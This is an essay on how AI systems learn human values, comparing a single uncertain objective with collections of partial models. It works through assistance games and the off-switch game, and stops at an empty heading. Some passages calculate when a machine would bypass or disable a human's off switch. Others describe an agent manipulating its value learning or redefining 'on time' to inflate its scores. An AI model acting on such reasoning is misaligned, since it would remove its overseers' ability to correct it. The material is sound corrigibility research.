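# Learning Human Values: One Optimised Objective or a Collection of Partial Models

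## What it means to have beliefs about values

Value learning is the study of AI systems that infer what people value from evidence such as their choices, corrections and statements. Programmers could instead write the values down in advance, but written lists tend to leave out things people care about. A system that infers values can get them wrong, so it needs a way to correct its beliefs. Researchers disagree about whether a system built to maximise one objective can detect such errors, or whether that takes several models at once.

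A fair amount of the disagreement arises because people use "learning values" to mean different things. This section first defines the terms using a small example, an assistant that books trips for one user who has not told it how she weighs money against time.

### Acquiring a value, believing something about values, having an objective

An assistant acquires a value when training changes what it tends to pursue. Suppose its developers reward it whenever the user accepts a booking. The user keeps accepting flights, and after a few hundred rounds the assistant books flights. We can safely conclude only that it is disposed to book flights, since it could learn to do this without representing the user.

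An assistant that has a belief about a user's values represents what the user wants with some degree of confidence, which evidence can raise or lower. Unlike a disposition, such a belief can be false. The assistant can also hold the belief without sharing the value, just as a travel agent who loves slow trains may know that her client wants to land before noon.

An objective is the quantity that developers build or train a system to maximise. For the booking assistant, this could be the number of accepted bookings, the commission on them, or how well each trip serves the user by her own standards. If the objective is bookings or commission, true beliefs about the user are useful to the assistant only insofar as they help it make a sale.

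Writers on the subject have not always distinguished having values from having beliefs about values. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, treats "value selection", "value loading" and "value learning" as names for one process, in which an agent selects the values it will come to possess. He then mentions two ways to model it: a probability distribution over values that shifts with new information, or a series of agents. In a series, if today's agent wants cheap trips and tomorrow's wants fast ones, today's agent has a reason, given its own values, to prevent the succession. With a distribution, the agent can keep the aim of serving the user while its estimate of what serves her changes. *Value learners and wireheading* describes a 2011 proposal by Dewey as an agent with a "mutable value system". Yet that agent follows a fixed instruction to take the action that scores best in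 expectation, and what changes is its distribution over possible value functions, which it updates from its history according to rules.

### Utility and expected utility

A utility function is a rule that gives every outcome a number, higher for better. Since people rarely know which outcome an action will bring, they also need a way to rank actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines the expected utility of an act A as the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each outcome o weighted by its probability given the act:

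EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) · U(o)

An expected utility maximiser is an agent that picks the action for which this sum is highest.

In the booking example, the assistant knows what each trip involves but not which utility function the user has. It can treat "what the user wants" as one more unknown fact about the world and average over it in the same way. Much of the later argument depends on this step. If the two hypotheses are "the user wants fast" and "the user wants cheap", the utilities of three trips might be as follows (the numbers are only for illustration).

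| | Flight | Train | Coach |
|---|---|---|---|
| If she wants fast | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| If she wants cheap | 0 | 7 | 10 |

If the two hypotheses are equally likely, the flight and the coach each have an expected utility of 5, and the train has 7. So the assistant books the train, which isn't the best option under either hypothesis but is tolerable under both.

This result depends on the size of the numbers as well as their order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with the choice of whether to take an umbrella when there is a 60% chance of rain. If being dry but encumbered is worth 5, being wet 0 and being dry and unencumbered 10, taking the umbrella is better than leaving it, by 5 to 4. If the three values are instead 4, 2 and 8, leaving it is better, by 4.4 to 4, although the outcomes are ranked the same. Similarly, if the train's value is lowered from 7 to 4 in both rows,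 each hypothetical user still ranks the three trips as before, but the train becomes the worst choice at even odds. An assistant that has learned only how the user ranks outcomes therefore hasn't learned enough to act under uncertainty.

Utility also has more than one meaning. Contemporary decision theorists mostly read it as strength of preference. Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick read it as pleasure or happiness, and Broome reads it as how good an outcome objectively is. If a user always books the earliest flight and always arrives miserable, her bookings are good evidence of her utility in the first sense but rather poor evidence of it in the others. The formula does not specify which sense of utility the assistant should estimate.

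### Bayes' rule and the two bookings

Before the first booking, the assistant gives each hypothesis a probability of 0.5. The probabilities it assigns before seeing a piece of evidence are its prior, and those it assigns afterwards are its posterior. It also needs a model of how the user's choices depend on what she wants. Suppose she makes a fast-looking choice, such as a flight over a coach, with probability 0.8 if she wants fast travel and 0.2 if she wants cheap travel, since thrifty people are sometimes in a hurry.

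The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* breaks the update, which philosophers call conditionalization, into simple steps. There are four possibilities here. She wants fast and makes a fast-looking choice (0.4), she wants fast and makes a cheap-looking one (0.1), she wants cheap and makes a fast-looking one (0.1), or she wants cheap and makes a cheap-looking one (0.4). Suppose she picks the flight. The two possibilities with a cheap-looking choice drop to zero, which leaves 0.4 and 0.1, and the assistant scales these up by a common factor until they sum to 1. Bayes' rule does all this in one line:

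P(fast | choice) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.80

If she makes a second fast-looking choice, the old posterior serves as the new prior:

P(fast | both choices) = (0.8 × 0.8) / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.94

This assumes that, given what she wants, one choice does not influence the next. Each fast-looking choice multiplies the odds on "fast" by four, from 1:1 to 4:1 to 16:1, and each cheap-looking choice divides them by four.

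After one choice that seems to favour speed, the flight has an expected utility of 8, the train still has 7 and the coach has fallen to 2, so the assistant switches to flights. The change in belief has changed its action without changing its objective. The answer to the opening question is therefore yes, in a modest sense, because a system that maximises a single objective can find out that its earlier estimate was wrong.

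How much the assistant can learn from the user's choices depends on the priors its designers give it. With a prior of 0.1 on "fast", the same two choices raise the assistant's credence in "fast" only to 0.31 and then to 0.64. Bayesians have long argued over which priors are allowed. Subjective Bayesians accept any coherent prior, while objective Bayesians also ask that it be free from bias, which is roughly why the example starts with even odds. A hypothesis with a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the user does. This applies to the hypothesis that the user simply hates flying, which appears in neither row of the table.

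Conditionalization also does not allow for a change of mind without new evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Einstein, who worked out in 1915 that general relativity implied an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for at least fifty years. He rightly became more confident in the theory, although he had made no new observation. People do something similar with their own values. Someone might look back over years of odd travel choices, for example, and realise that she just wanted to be home for dinner.

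The best-known argument that degrees of belief should follow these rules is about betting. Someone with 0.75 confidence in a claim and 0.30 in its negation should be willing to pay $75 for a bet that returns $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for a bet that returns $100 if it is false. If she buys both bets, she pays $105 and gets back $100 whatever happens. The argument is less compelling for claims about values than for claims about the weather. I suspect this is mainly because a bet needs someone to settle it, and it is not obvious who could settle a bet on what the user really wants.

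The difference between a disposition and a belief matters when the assistant learns something new about the user's past choices. Suppose she mentions that her employer paid for both flights. A thrifty person spending someone else's money would pick the flight just as readily, so the probability of each choice is now 0.8 under either hypothesis. The two bookings cancel out of Bayes' rule, the probability of "fast" falls from 0.94 back to 0.5, and the assistant goes back to choosing the train. An assistant that had only learned a disposition to book flights would have nothing to recompute, and would keep booking them until the user had rejected several. The assistant with beliefs can do better only if its model already includes who pays as a variable.

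### Reward models

Developers of large AI systems more often train a reward model than write out a table of utilities. A reward model is a network that learns to score outputs as people would. For the booking assistant, developers might show people pairs of itineraries, record which one each person picks, and train the network until its scores agree with the picks.

A reward model is something between a belief and an objective. Its score for an itinerary is an estimate of what people would approve of, and it can be wrong. But a single score includes no measure of confidence, so the train could get a 7 whether the training data contained thousands of similar trips or none. Once developers train an assistant to maximise that score, the estimate becomes the objective, errors included. One response is to train several separate models, called an ensemble, combine their outputs by a stated rule,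 and treat disagreement among them as a sign of doubt.

### What the members of a collection stand for

When there are several models, it matters what each one describes. So far, "fast" and "cheap" have been rival hypotheses about one person. At most one of them is true, and their weights are probabilities, so raising one lowers the other.

The same labels could instead belong to specialist models, which each cover one kind of case and make no predictions about the rest. Perhaps the user wants speed on work trips and low prices on holidays. Both models are then right, and a model's weight measures how well it has predicted her choices in the cases it covers. Two work trips on which she seems to prefer speed are no evidence against the holiday model. After those two trips, an assistant that pooled all her choices and treated the models as rivals would be 94% sure that she also wants the fastest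 route on holiday.

The labels could also stand for two people who are travelling together. Ana wants a fast trip and Ben wants a cheap one. Their weights are then shares of influence over the decision, and learning more about Ana is no reason to count Ben for less. But if Ana does the clicking and the assistant applies Bayes' rule as if there were a single user, two clicks leave Ben with a weight of 0.06. The assistant would be misinterpreting the weights, and more data would not correct that.

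Comparing two people's utilities also raises a problem of units. If utility measures individual preference, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, there is no clear way to say that one person's 10 equals another's, because no single set of preferences spans them both. A milder version of this problem arises even with one user. Multiplying every number in the "cheap" row by ten doesn't change what a user who wants cheap travel would choose, but at 0.80 on "fast" the coach now scores highest, with 20 against 19.6 for the train and 8 for the flight. So any aggregation rule, the procedure that turns several verdicts into one action, needs a decision about scale that can't be inferred from the user's choices within each row.

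### The two views

On the first view, one objective is enough, provided that the system is uncertain what the objective contains. The assistant maximises the user's utility. It starts from a prior over complete hypotheses, each of which gives a probability to every possible observation, then updates by Bayes' rule and takes the action with the highest expected utility. The assistance game, in which a human and a machine share a reward function that only the human knows, is a formal version of this. Discovering an error is then a large shift in the posterior, and the system has an incentive to look for such shifts because better information leads to better trips. The view builds on one of four theses about preferences and AI that *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists: rational agency is the maximisation of expected utility, and designers should build and analyse AI systems accordingly.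 Under two of the other theses, a system that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible, and a system that serves several people should do the same for their aggregate preferences.

On the second view, a fixed objective is the wrong structure, and values are better learned by many partial models that gain or lose influence according to their record, as specialists do in some prediction algorithms. This view comes partly from doubt about fixed goals. In *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that human goals often change, that people often welcome the change, and that none of this stopped humans from becoming far more capable than other apes. The view also comes from doubt about complete hypotheses. Ngo argues in *Why I'm not a Bayesian* (2024) that people mostly reason with models that are partly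 true. For example, the model of a spherical Earth is fine for astronomy but useless for deciding where to ski. He thinks Bayesian reasoning is the special case in which someone has already constructed all the relevant hypotheses and exactly one of them is exactly true. "She wants fast" looks much more like the spherical Earth model than like a hypothesis that could be exactly true.

Defenders of the first view have replies to both. A commenter on *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals* observes that a system can optimise its actions while still doing Bayesian updates on what its utility function should be, so a "fixed goal" need not be a fixed list of things to want. A commenter on *Why I'm not a Bayesian* answers that a Bayesian can evaluate every claim, including its context, inside one large model of the world, and so doesn't need to leave the framework. The same commenter grants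 that Bayesianism offers little guidance on how to build such a model. This matters for the booking assistant because its designers must expand two rows in a table into a model that covers a real traveller.

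## One optimiser that is uncertain about its objective

The case for a single objective starts from the difference between serving a person's values and sharing them. A machine can learn by watching people in the morning that they often want coffee, but nobody wants the machine itself to want coffee. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use this example to argue that a machine should have one fixed objective, to maximise the human's reward, and should get better at it as it learns what the human finds rewarding.

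A machine built this way can revise its estimate of someone's values without changing its aim, so it has no reason to resist the revision. If the argument works, asking questions, learning from corrections and accepting a shutdown all follow from that one aim, and programmers needn't add them separately.

### Dewey's value learner

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, gave the idea an early formal statement, with the agent mentioned earlier that keeps a distribution over a pool of possible utility functions. Let h be a complete interaction history, which contains every action the agent takes and every observation it receives up to some final step. The agent picks the action a with the highest value of

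V(a) = Σ_h P(h | past, a) · Σ_U P(U | h) · U(h)

The inner sum scores one possible future with every utility function in the pool, weighting each function by its probability given that future. The outer sum averages these scores over all the futures that might follow the action.

The weights are P(U | h) rather than the agent's current probabilities, so evidence it has not yet received affects its choice. When the two hypotheses are equally likely, the booking assistant can book the train at once for an expected utility of 7. If it can first watch the user make one more choice, of a kind that matches her real wishes 80% of the time, it will become 80% sure of one hypothesis and book the flight or the coach, for an expected utility of 8. If it can ask her directly and she answers accurately, it gets 10. Asking can therefore raise expected utility by up to 3, and the assistant should ask whenever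 the interruption would reduce the user's utility by less than that.

An agent that scores futures by the beliefs it will hold in them has no reason to arrange convenient beliefs if it updates correctly. Suppose the assistant asks a leading question to get the answer "cheap is fine", so that it can book whatever is easiest. The leading question is part of the history h, so if the user would have given that answer whatever she wanted, a correct P(U | h) gives the answer no weight. More generally, a Bayesian agent can't expect its own belief to move in a particular direction. Before the extra observation, the assistant thinks its credence in "fast" is equally likely to end at 0.8 or 0.2, which average to its current 0.5. Armstrong holds that the problem of manipulated value learning has a full solution for agents with probability distributions over utility functions, but adds that nobody yet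 knows of general agents with these features.

All of this depends on P(U | h) being right. Dewey's formula takes it as given, so someone still has to decide which histories count as evidence for which utility function.

### The assistance game, step by step

The assistance game supplies part of the answer by making the user a second player. In Dewey's formula, she is just one more source of observations. In the game, she knows her own values and acts on them, so the machine can reason about why she acts as she does.

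1. A random draw from a prior fixes a starting state and a hidden parameter θ, which determines the human's reward function. The human sees θ and the machine does not, but both know the prior.
2. The human takes an action, a_H, which depends on the state s and on θ.
3. The machine updates its belief b by Bayes' rule. Each value of θ gains or loses according to how likely it made the action: b′(θ) ∝ P(a_H | s, θ) · b(θ).
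4. The machine acts. Both players receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_M; θ), where a_M is the machine's action. The world moves to a new state and the cycle repeats, with θ unchanged.

In the 2016 version, the two players move at the same time, so the machine responds to the human's action one step later. In many later versions, the human moves first. The machine's choices in the 2016 version can depend only on the states and actions it has observed. Its goal is to maximise the reward, but it can't observe the reward directly, so it has to infer θ from what the human does.

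Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the best pair of strategies depends only on the current state and the machine's belief about θ. This reduces a two-player problem to a single-agent planning problem with a hidden state, which is exponentially easier than the general case but still very hard. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduces the complexity by another exponential factor without losing optimality, and drops the requirement that the human be perfectly rational. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes AssistanceZero, a system that plays in Minecraft, as the first scalable approach.

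The shared reward also gives the human a reason to teach. Inverse reinforcement learning, the older method the game builds on, infers a reward function from behaviour by assuming that the person acts as an expert would if nobody were watching. That is often a poor way to act in an assistance game because, as *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) notes, informative behaviour makes the machine more helpful.

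Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which a human values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. She makes two items in any mix, and the machine then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52. Working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, because one of each is worth only 1.00. But a machine that initially considered either preference equally likely would take two paperclips as a sign that she prefers them, and would make 90 more, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.04, but the machine makes 50 of each, which is worth 50 to her, or 3.2 more than the 90 paperclips.

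### When uncertainty makes no difference

Once the human has made her two items, the machine in the office-supplies game will learn nothing more about θ, so it needs only the mean of its belief to choose what to make. If the mean is m, the three options are worth 90m, 50 and 90(1 − m). A machine that is sure θ is 0.5 and a machine that gives even odds to θ being 0 or 1 will therefore both make 50 of each.

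This holds for any agent with no more information to come. If the probabilities of the utility functions stay fixed whatever happens, the order of averaging doesn't matter:

Σ_U P(U) · E[U(o) | a] = E[Ū(o) | a], where Ū(o) = Σ_U P(U) · U(o)

So the uncertain agent behaves like an agent that is certain of the average utility function Ū. If the booking assistant considers its two candidate utility functions equally likely, it makes the same choices as one that is certain its user values the flight at 5, the train at 7 and the coach at 5.

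A machine that is uncertain about human values can still take risks. The assistant seemed cautious when it booked the train, but that choice depended on the train being worth 7. If the train were worth 4, an equally uncertain assistant would take a trip that has a 50% chance of being the worst possible one. Doubt about the objective changes behaviour only through what the machine may still learn, so a designer who wants doubt to produce caution or deference has to make sure that more evidence can arrive and that the machine's actions affect whether it does.

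### The off-switch game

An off switch gives the machine this kind of choice. A machine that knows its objective generally has a reason to stop people from using the switch, since it can't achieve much once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine that is uncertain about its objective would leave the switch alone.

In the game, the machine has a plan whose value to the human is U. Only the human knows U, though she can't simply write down her utility function. The machine moves first and has three options. It can act at once and bypass her, for a payoff of U. It can switch itself off, for a payoff of 0. Or it can defer by announcing the plan and letting her either allow it, for U, or switch the machine off, for 0.

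Suppose the plan is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. If the machine defers to a human who makes no errors, she allows the plan when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. Deferring is worth 4 more than acting at once, which is the expected harm she prevents (0.4 × 10).

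The general theorem has the same form. If the human always chooses correctly, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the machine assigns some probability to the plan being good and some to its being bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the theorem that free information never has negative expected value. Pressing the switch is evidence about U, and the machine does better by letting the human supply it.

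The argument works only if the human's decision depends on U. If a random event such as a lightning strike could turn the machine off instead, regardless of whether the plan was good, and the plan went ahead with probability q, deferring would be worth 2q. That never exceeds 2, so the machine would do at least as well by acting, even though it would be just as uncertain about U as when the human decides.

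Real people make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the plan is good or bad, deferring is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

This is more than 2 as long as e is below 0.4. If the machine becomes 95% confident that the plan is good, acting is worth 9 and deferring 9.5 − 10e, so the machine prefers to bypass the human if she errs more than 5% of the time. In general, when the gain and the loss are the same size and the machine thinks the plan is more likely good than bad, it defers only if the human is less likely to be wrong than it is.

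| Belief that the plan is good | Value if good / if bad | Act | Defer, error-free human | Deferring wins while e is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | +10 / −10 | 2 | 6 | 0.4 |
| 0.95 | +10 / −10 | 9 | 9.5 | 0.05 |
| 0.95 | +10 / −100 | 4.5 | 9.5 | 0.34 |
| 1 | +10 / −10 | 10 | 10 | never (a tie at e = 0) |

The third row helps the case for a single objective. A machine that is 95% confident will still defer to a rather unreliable person if the bad outcome is ten times as large as the good one. The last row is the case that worries people, because a machine that is certain the plan is good will defer only to someone who never errs, and even then it gains nothing by deferring. Being certain about a person's values isn't enough to put a machine in that row, because the person may know facts about the world that the machine lacks.

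### Human error and the right amount of doubt

A single error rate is a crude model of a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a human who errs mostly when little is at stake. She allows the plan with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where β measures how noisy her choices are. With stakes of ±10, a β of 10 gives an error rate of 27%, and the 40% limit in the first row corresponds to a β of about 25. If the machine's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring over the best alternative is

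Δ = σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · Pr(C)

Here π′ is the rate at which the human becomes more likely to allow the plan as its true value rises, and Pr(C) is the probability that she overrides the machine's best guess. The second term is the machine's expected loss if her overrides were random. The first term has to outweigh it, which requires both substantial uncertainty in the machine and a human whose decisions follow the value of the plan. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone shouldn't give the toddler an off switch, because the car has little uncertainty about what it should do and the toddler can't judge the driving.

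If a machine defers more when it is more uncertain, a designer might try to make it more uncertain than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled this too, with a machine that gets a noisy reading of a customer's preferences. The machine produced the most value when its uncertainty matched that of the correct Bayesian posterior. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to defer but, past a certain point, reduced the value, and the loss grew as the machine had more actions to choose from. The researchers conclude that an overconfident machine is hard to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective. The machine's confidence therefore has to be accurate, which is hard to achieve when its task is to learn something its designers couldn't write down.

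The normal distribution and the smooth error curve are convenient assumptions. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, removed both. They allow any belief about U and any pattern of errors, and show that the machine's best choice depends on only five numbers:

- p, the probability that the plan is good
- g, the average gain when it is good
- l, the average (negative) value when it is bad
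- r₊, the probability that the human chooses correctly when the plan is good
- r₋, the probability that she chooses correctly when it is bad

Acting is worth p·g + (1 − p)·l, and deferring is worth p·r₊·g + (1 − p)(1 − r₋)·l. (The theorem as printed has r₋ where the proof has 1 − r₋, and only the proof's version gives sensible answers.) Acting is therefore better when p(1 − r₊)g + (1 − p)·r₋·l > 0. The first term is the good the human would wrongly block, and the second is the harm she would rightly prevent. With the numbers used above, the condition is 10e − 4 > 0, so the limit is again 0.4.

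The two kinds of error reduce the value of deferring by different amounts. At a belief of 0.6, deferring is worth 4 if the person approves every good plan but misses half the bad ones, and 3 if they catch every bad plan but block half the good ones. If they approve everything, deferring is worth 2, the same as acting at once, so the machine gains nothing by asking.

The off-switch game is a small model in which the switch is the machine's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a machine with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs elsewhere and then decide. A related objection, known as fully updated deference, is that a machine with nothing left to learn about U can't gain information by deferring, so it loses that reason to defer. Ryan Carey has built counterexamples in which the machine's assumptions are wrong, and *Core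 Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) adapts a version of the game in which the human and the machine observe different things.

### Learning to play the game

Most of the theory describes what ideal players would do and leaves open whether real players could learn to do it. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient learning algorithms with guarantees. In its version of the game, the human and the assistant play T rounds. In each round, the human has a preference, which may change between rounds, and takes an action. The assistant sees the action but not the preference, and responds. Both then see a reward between 0 and 1.

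The game is difficult because the players must develop a code. The human decides which action to take for each preference, and the assistant decides how to respond to each action. With ten preferences and five actions on each side, there are about 30 billion pairs of strategies. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues measure success by regret, the gap between what the players earn and a benchmark of 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best pair of strategies in hindsight would have earned.

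When the two sides learn separately, regret against the benchmark over T rounds grows roughly as T to the power 3/4. If they agree beforehand on a code for announcing changes of strategy, it grows roughly as the square root of T. Ignoring constants, regret after 10,000 rounds is 1,000 in the first case and 100 in the second, or 0.1 and 0.01 per round. In both cases, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows. If the best pair would have earned 0.9 per round, the algorithms guarantee close to 0.57 per round in the long run, and they may do better.

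No efficient algorithm can guarantee a share larger than 63% unless two classes of computational problems, RP and NP, are the same, which few computer scientists expect. The proof shows that finding a good code would also solve the maximum coverage problem. Each response by the assistant satisfies some set of preferences, and with k signals available, the players have to choose the k sets that together cover as many preferences as possible. Computer scientists have known since the 1990s that this is hard to do well in the worst case.

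A second impossibility result shows that the guarantees hold only if the sequence of preferences is fixed before play begins. If an opponent can choose each preference after seeing the history of play, then with three preferences and two signals the players lose at least a sixth of a point per round, however long they play. The guarantees therefore don't cover a user whose tastes shift because of what the assistant books, although few users will shift in the most damaging way every time.

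The assumptions limit how far these results support the case for a single objective. The human has to follow a prescribed algorithm that works out a plan for both players, carries out her half and changes the plan rarely enough for the assistant to keep up. The assistant also sees the actual reward after every round. The booking assistant would therefore learn after each trip how good the trip really was for the user, which is most of what a value learner is trying to find out. Because the assistant sees the reward, it can pursue the objective it shares with the human without a prior or posterior over θ. It keeps a separate copy of a standard learning algorithm for each action the human can take, and updates only the copy that matches the action it has just seen.

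### One round to correct a mistake

Bayesian updating can also fail when the data are accurate and the true hypothesis is among those considered. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows this with two players who build a shape from blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and each player will add one more. The goal is either to put both new blocks at the side or to put one at the side and one on top, in either order.

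Let b be the machine's prior on the first goal, and suppose it interprets the human literally, as inverse reinforcement learning does, by assuming that she builds as if alone. Suppose she has the first goal and places her block at the side. Someone with that goal would certainly do this, and someone with the second goal would do it half the time. By Bayes' rule, the machine's belief in the first goal rises only to 2b/(1 + b), however rational it takes her to be. If b is 0.2, the belief reaches 1/3, so the machine puts its block on top and builds the wrong shape. If she places her block on top instead, the machine becomes certain of the second goal and again builds the wrong shape. Whenever b is below 1/3, a human with the first goal has no move that leads to the shape she wants.

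Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's remedy is to have the machine assume that the human expects a literal reading of her actions. Someone with the second goal would then place her block on top, since that leaves no doubt about what she wants. A block at the side must therefore mean the first goal, so the machine's probability for that goal becomes 1, whatever nonzero value it started at. They prove that this single round of reasoning about each other is enough for optimal play in a class of games they call action-separable. In these games, every goal has its own signal, and the human gives up nothing by signalling. Finding the strategies takes about as much computation as planning for a goal the machine already knows.

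The proof covers players who approach perfect rationality, and the human may have little reason to signal. If she has the second goal and b is low, placing a block at the side would almost certainly have worked as well, because a literal machine would have put its own block on top. As this hypothetical machine chooses more reliably, the human's precision has to grow exponentially for the signal to stay clear.

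Other researchers have questioned this kind of inference because the user may not be trying to teach. Suppose that in the block game b is 0.2 and accurate, and the human builds as if alone. A literal machine always builds the second shape, so it is right 80% of the time. The machine that looks for signals is right 60% of the time, because it misreads half the people who have the second goal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that their machine is more responsive to the human even when its model of her is wrong. Anyone who learns how it interprets her moves can get either shape, whereas the literal machine never builds the first shape for the 20% who want it.

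## The case against building a value learner around a fixed objective

The booking assistant can revise its estimate of what its user wants, but it always aims to maximise her utility and considers only the hypotheses its designers gave it. Critics have four main objections to this kind of design. Some apply to any system with a single objective, while others apply only if the list of hypotheses can't grow.

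### When concepts change

Ngo thinks the expected utility maximiser is a poor model of agents that learn. It keeps its beliefs and goals separate, so it can revise its beliefs without changing its goals. People and neural networks build complex concepts out of simpler ones, and they use the same concepts to represent how the world is and how they want it to be. When a concept changes, the goals that depend on it change too. He grants that expected utility theory works well for one-off choices from a fixed set of options. It is much harder to apply to a long series of choices by an agent that is still learning, partly because such an agent often acts on habits it picked up by trial and error, before it understands why they work.

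Suppose the assistant's user has always thought a good trip is quick and fairly priced. Then she reads about the emissions from her flights. She still likes to arrive early, but a good trip now also has to be fairly clean. After her two earlier flights, the assistant is 94% sure that she wants fast travel. She then picks a slower, cleaner option over a flight three times in a row. The assistant has only two utility functions, "fast" and "cheap", so it treats each choice as evidence that she wants cheap travel and divides the odds on "fast" by four. After two such choices the odds are even and it books the train, which happens to suit her. After the third, its credence in "fast" is 0.2 and the coach scores 8 against the train's 7, so it books her a coach trip that takes all day. More bookings won't correct this, because neither utility function distinguishes between trips that differ only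 in emissions.

Defenders of the single objective can reply that the user's goal never changed. She always wanted to avoid doing harm, and she has now learned a fact about flying. If her utility function covers complete outcomes, including the state of the atmosphere, it is the same before and after she reads the article. A designer could therefore aim at what she would prefer if she were better informed. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* accepts this as a partial solution for changes that come from learning or reflection. But people also take up an art form in order to come to appreciate it, or adapt their wishes to an oppressive situation. Their later preferences are no better informed than their earlier ones, so the assistant can't decide which to serve by asking which are better informed.

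The reply also needs a description of outcomes that already includes everything the user might come to care about. Petersen (2020) points out in *Machines learning values* that even a system far more capable than people couldn't track the world in full detail. It would have to ignore differences that don't matter, such as most rearrangements of the particles in a chair, and which differences matter depends on its goals. So Ngo seems to be right that goals and concepts are hard to separate.

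One reason to try anyway is Petersen's warning that an agent might learn abstractions that make its goals look achieved instead of ones that help achieve them. For example, an assistant that can change its own concept of "on time" could raise its scores by counting arrivals half an hour late as punctual.

Joining goals to beliefs doesn't rule out maximisation either. Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, treats a goal as a belief so rigid that the agent changes the world to fit it. Leaving aside the value of information, such an agent maximises expected utility if an outcome's utility is defined as the logarithm of the probability the agent gives it.

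### Goals that an agent can't reconsider

A child who loves spaceships at eight may love astronautical engineering at eighteen and the theory of magnetic materials at thirty. nostalgebraist (2022) uses a similar example in *wrapper-minds are the enemy* to argue that people's values grow with their understanding, while an agent with a fixed goal has to serve the eight-year-old's idea of a spaceship forever. He calls such an agent a wrapper-mind because its goal is wrapped around its intelligence, directing its thinking but unable to be changed by it. Even if the agent comes to understand that its goal is naive, this gives it no reason to revise the goal.

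The essay also argues that values must be revisable to be about anything in the world. A parent who claims to love a child unconditionally would probably find that the love had conditions if a machine replaced the child's mind with Napoleon's. A similar principle for beliefs, Cromwell's law, advises against assigning a probability of exactly 0 or 1 to anything that could turn out otherwise.

Another worry is that a powerful optimiser will find the outcome that scores highest on its value function. That outcome tends to be extreme, and extreme outcomes tend to score badly on other value functions, even those that mostly agree with the first. An assistant that has learned all of its user's preferences except her need for sleep will book her a 4 a.m. flight to save a euro. Donald Hobson disputes this in the comments on nostalgebraist's essay. He thinks that if someone wants three things and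 the optimiser pursues two of them, the result is probably still pretty good for her. That seems right if the third thing is independent of the other two, but not if the optimiser can get more of those two by giving up the third, as with sleep and cheap flights.

The essay is, by its own description, "more poetic than argumentative". Its main evidence that such minds are avoidable is that humans and most trained models don't have this structure. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, replies that this doesn't settle what will happen later. In his view, agents without fixed goals would still have reason to build or become agents with fixed goals, because a fixed goal allows more efficient use of resources. For example, a person might become a werewolf at every full moon. If the human keeps turning a switch on and the werewolf keeps turning it off, both waste effort. Both could do better by binding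 themselves to a compromise, after which they would act like a single agent with a single goal.

Another version of this reply starts from training. A system trained in a few familiar settings can rely on a set of habits. If the settings are too varied for that, it has to invent new habits, and training will favour systems whose new habits serve the training reward. Any other aim loses some reward in some setting, so training gradually removes it. Critics answer that a system with a different aim could understand what earns reward and behave accordingly, so training would reward it just as much. It could also avoid further changes by ceasing to explore. If "varied enough" just means "varied enough to produce a reward-seeker", the claim is true by definition. Even the argument's proponents expect real training to produce something messier, much as evolution did with humans. The argument makes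 a drift towards fixed goals plausible, but doesn't show how far the drift goes.

Both replies are predictions about what AI systems will become. Neither shows that a fixed goal is a good way to learn someone's values, so a reader could accept both and still share nostalgebraist's worry.

Hobson comments that a goal can change without becoming wiser. A machine that makes paperclips until it sees a walrus in a hat, and then switches to staples, has a goal that responds to experience. But very few of the possible rules for changing goals resemble the way people reconsider theirs. Charlie Steiner adds that a designer who wants a goal to develop can write that development into the goal, just as the universe changes while following fixed equations.

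The value learners described so far do this only in part, because their aim is fixed but its content depends on a person. A commenter, Darcey, imagines a paperclip maximiser that has to learn from people what a paperclip is. It learns that paperclips are for holding paper together, so it needs people and paper to keep existing, and if people start clipping thicker stacks, it makes bigger clips. People could also redirect it by using the word "paperclip" for something else. The original assistance game allows less development, because its hidden parameter θ never changes. A machine playing that game with the spaceship lover would have to treat 22 years of changing enthusiasms as noisy evidence of one constant preference. A designer can let θ change, but then has to specify in advance how it may change.

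### Whether there is a utility function to find

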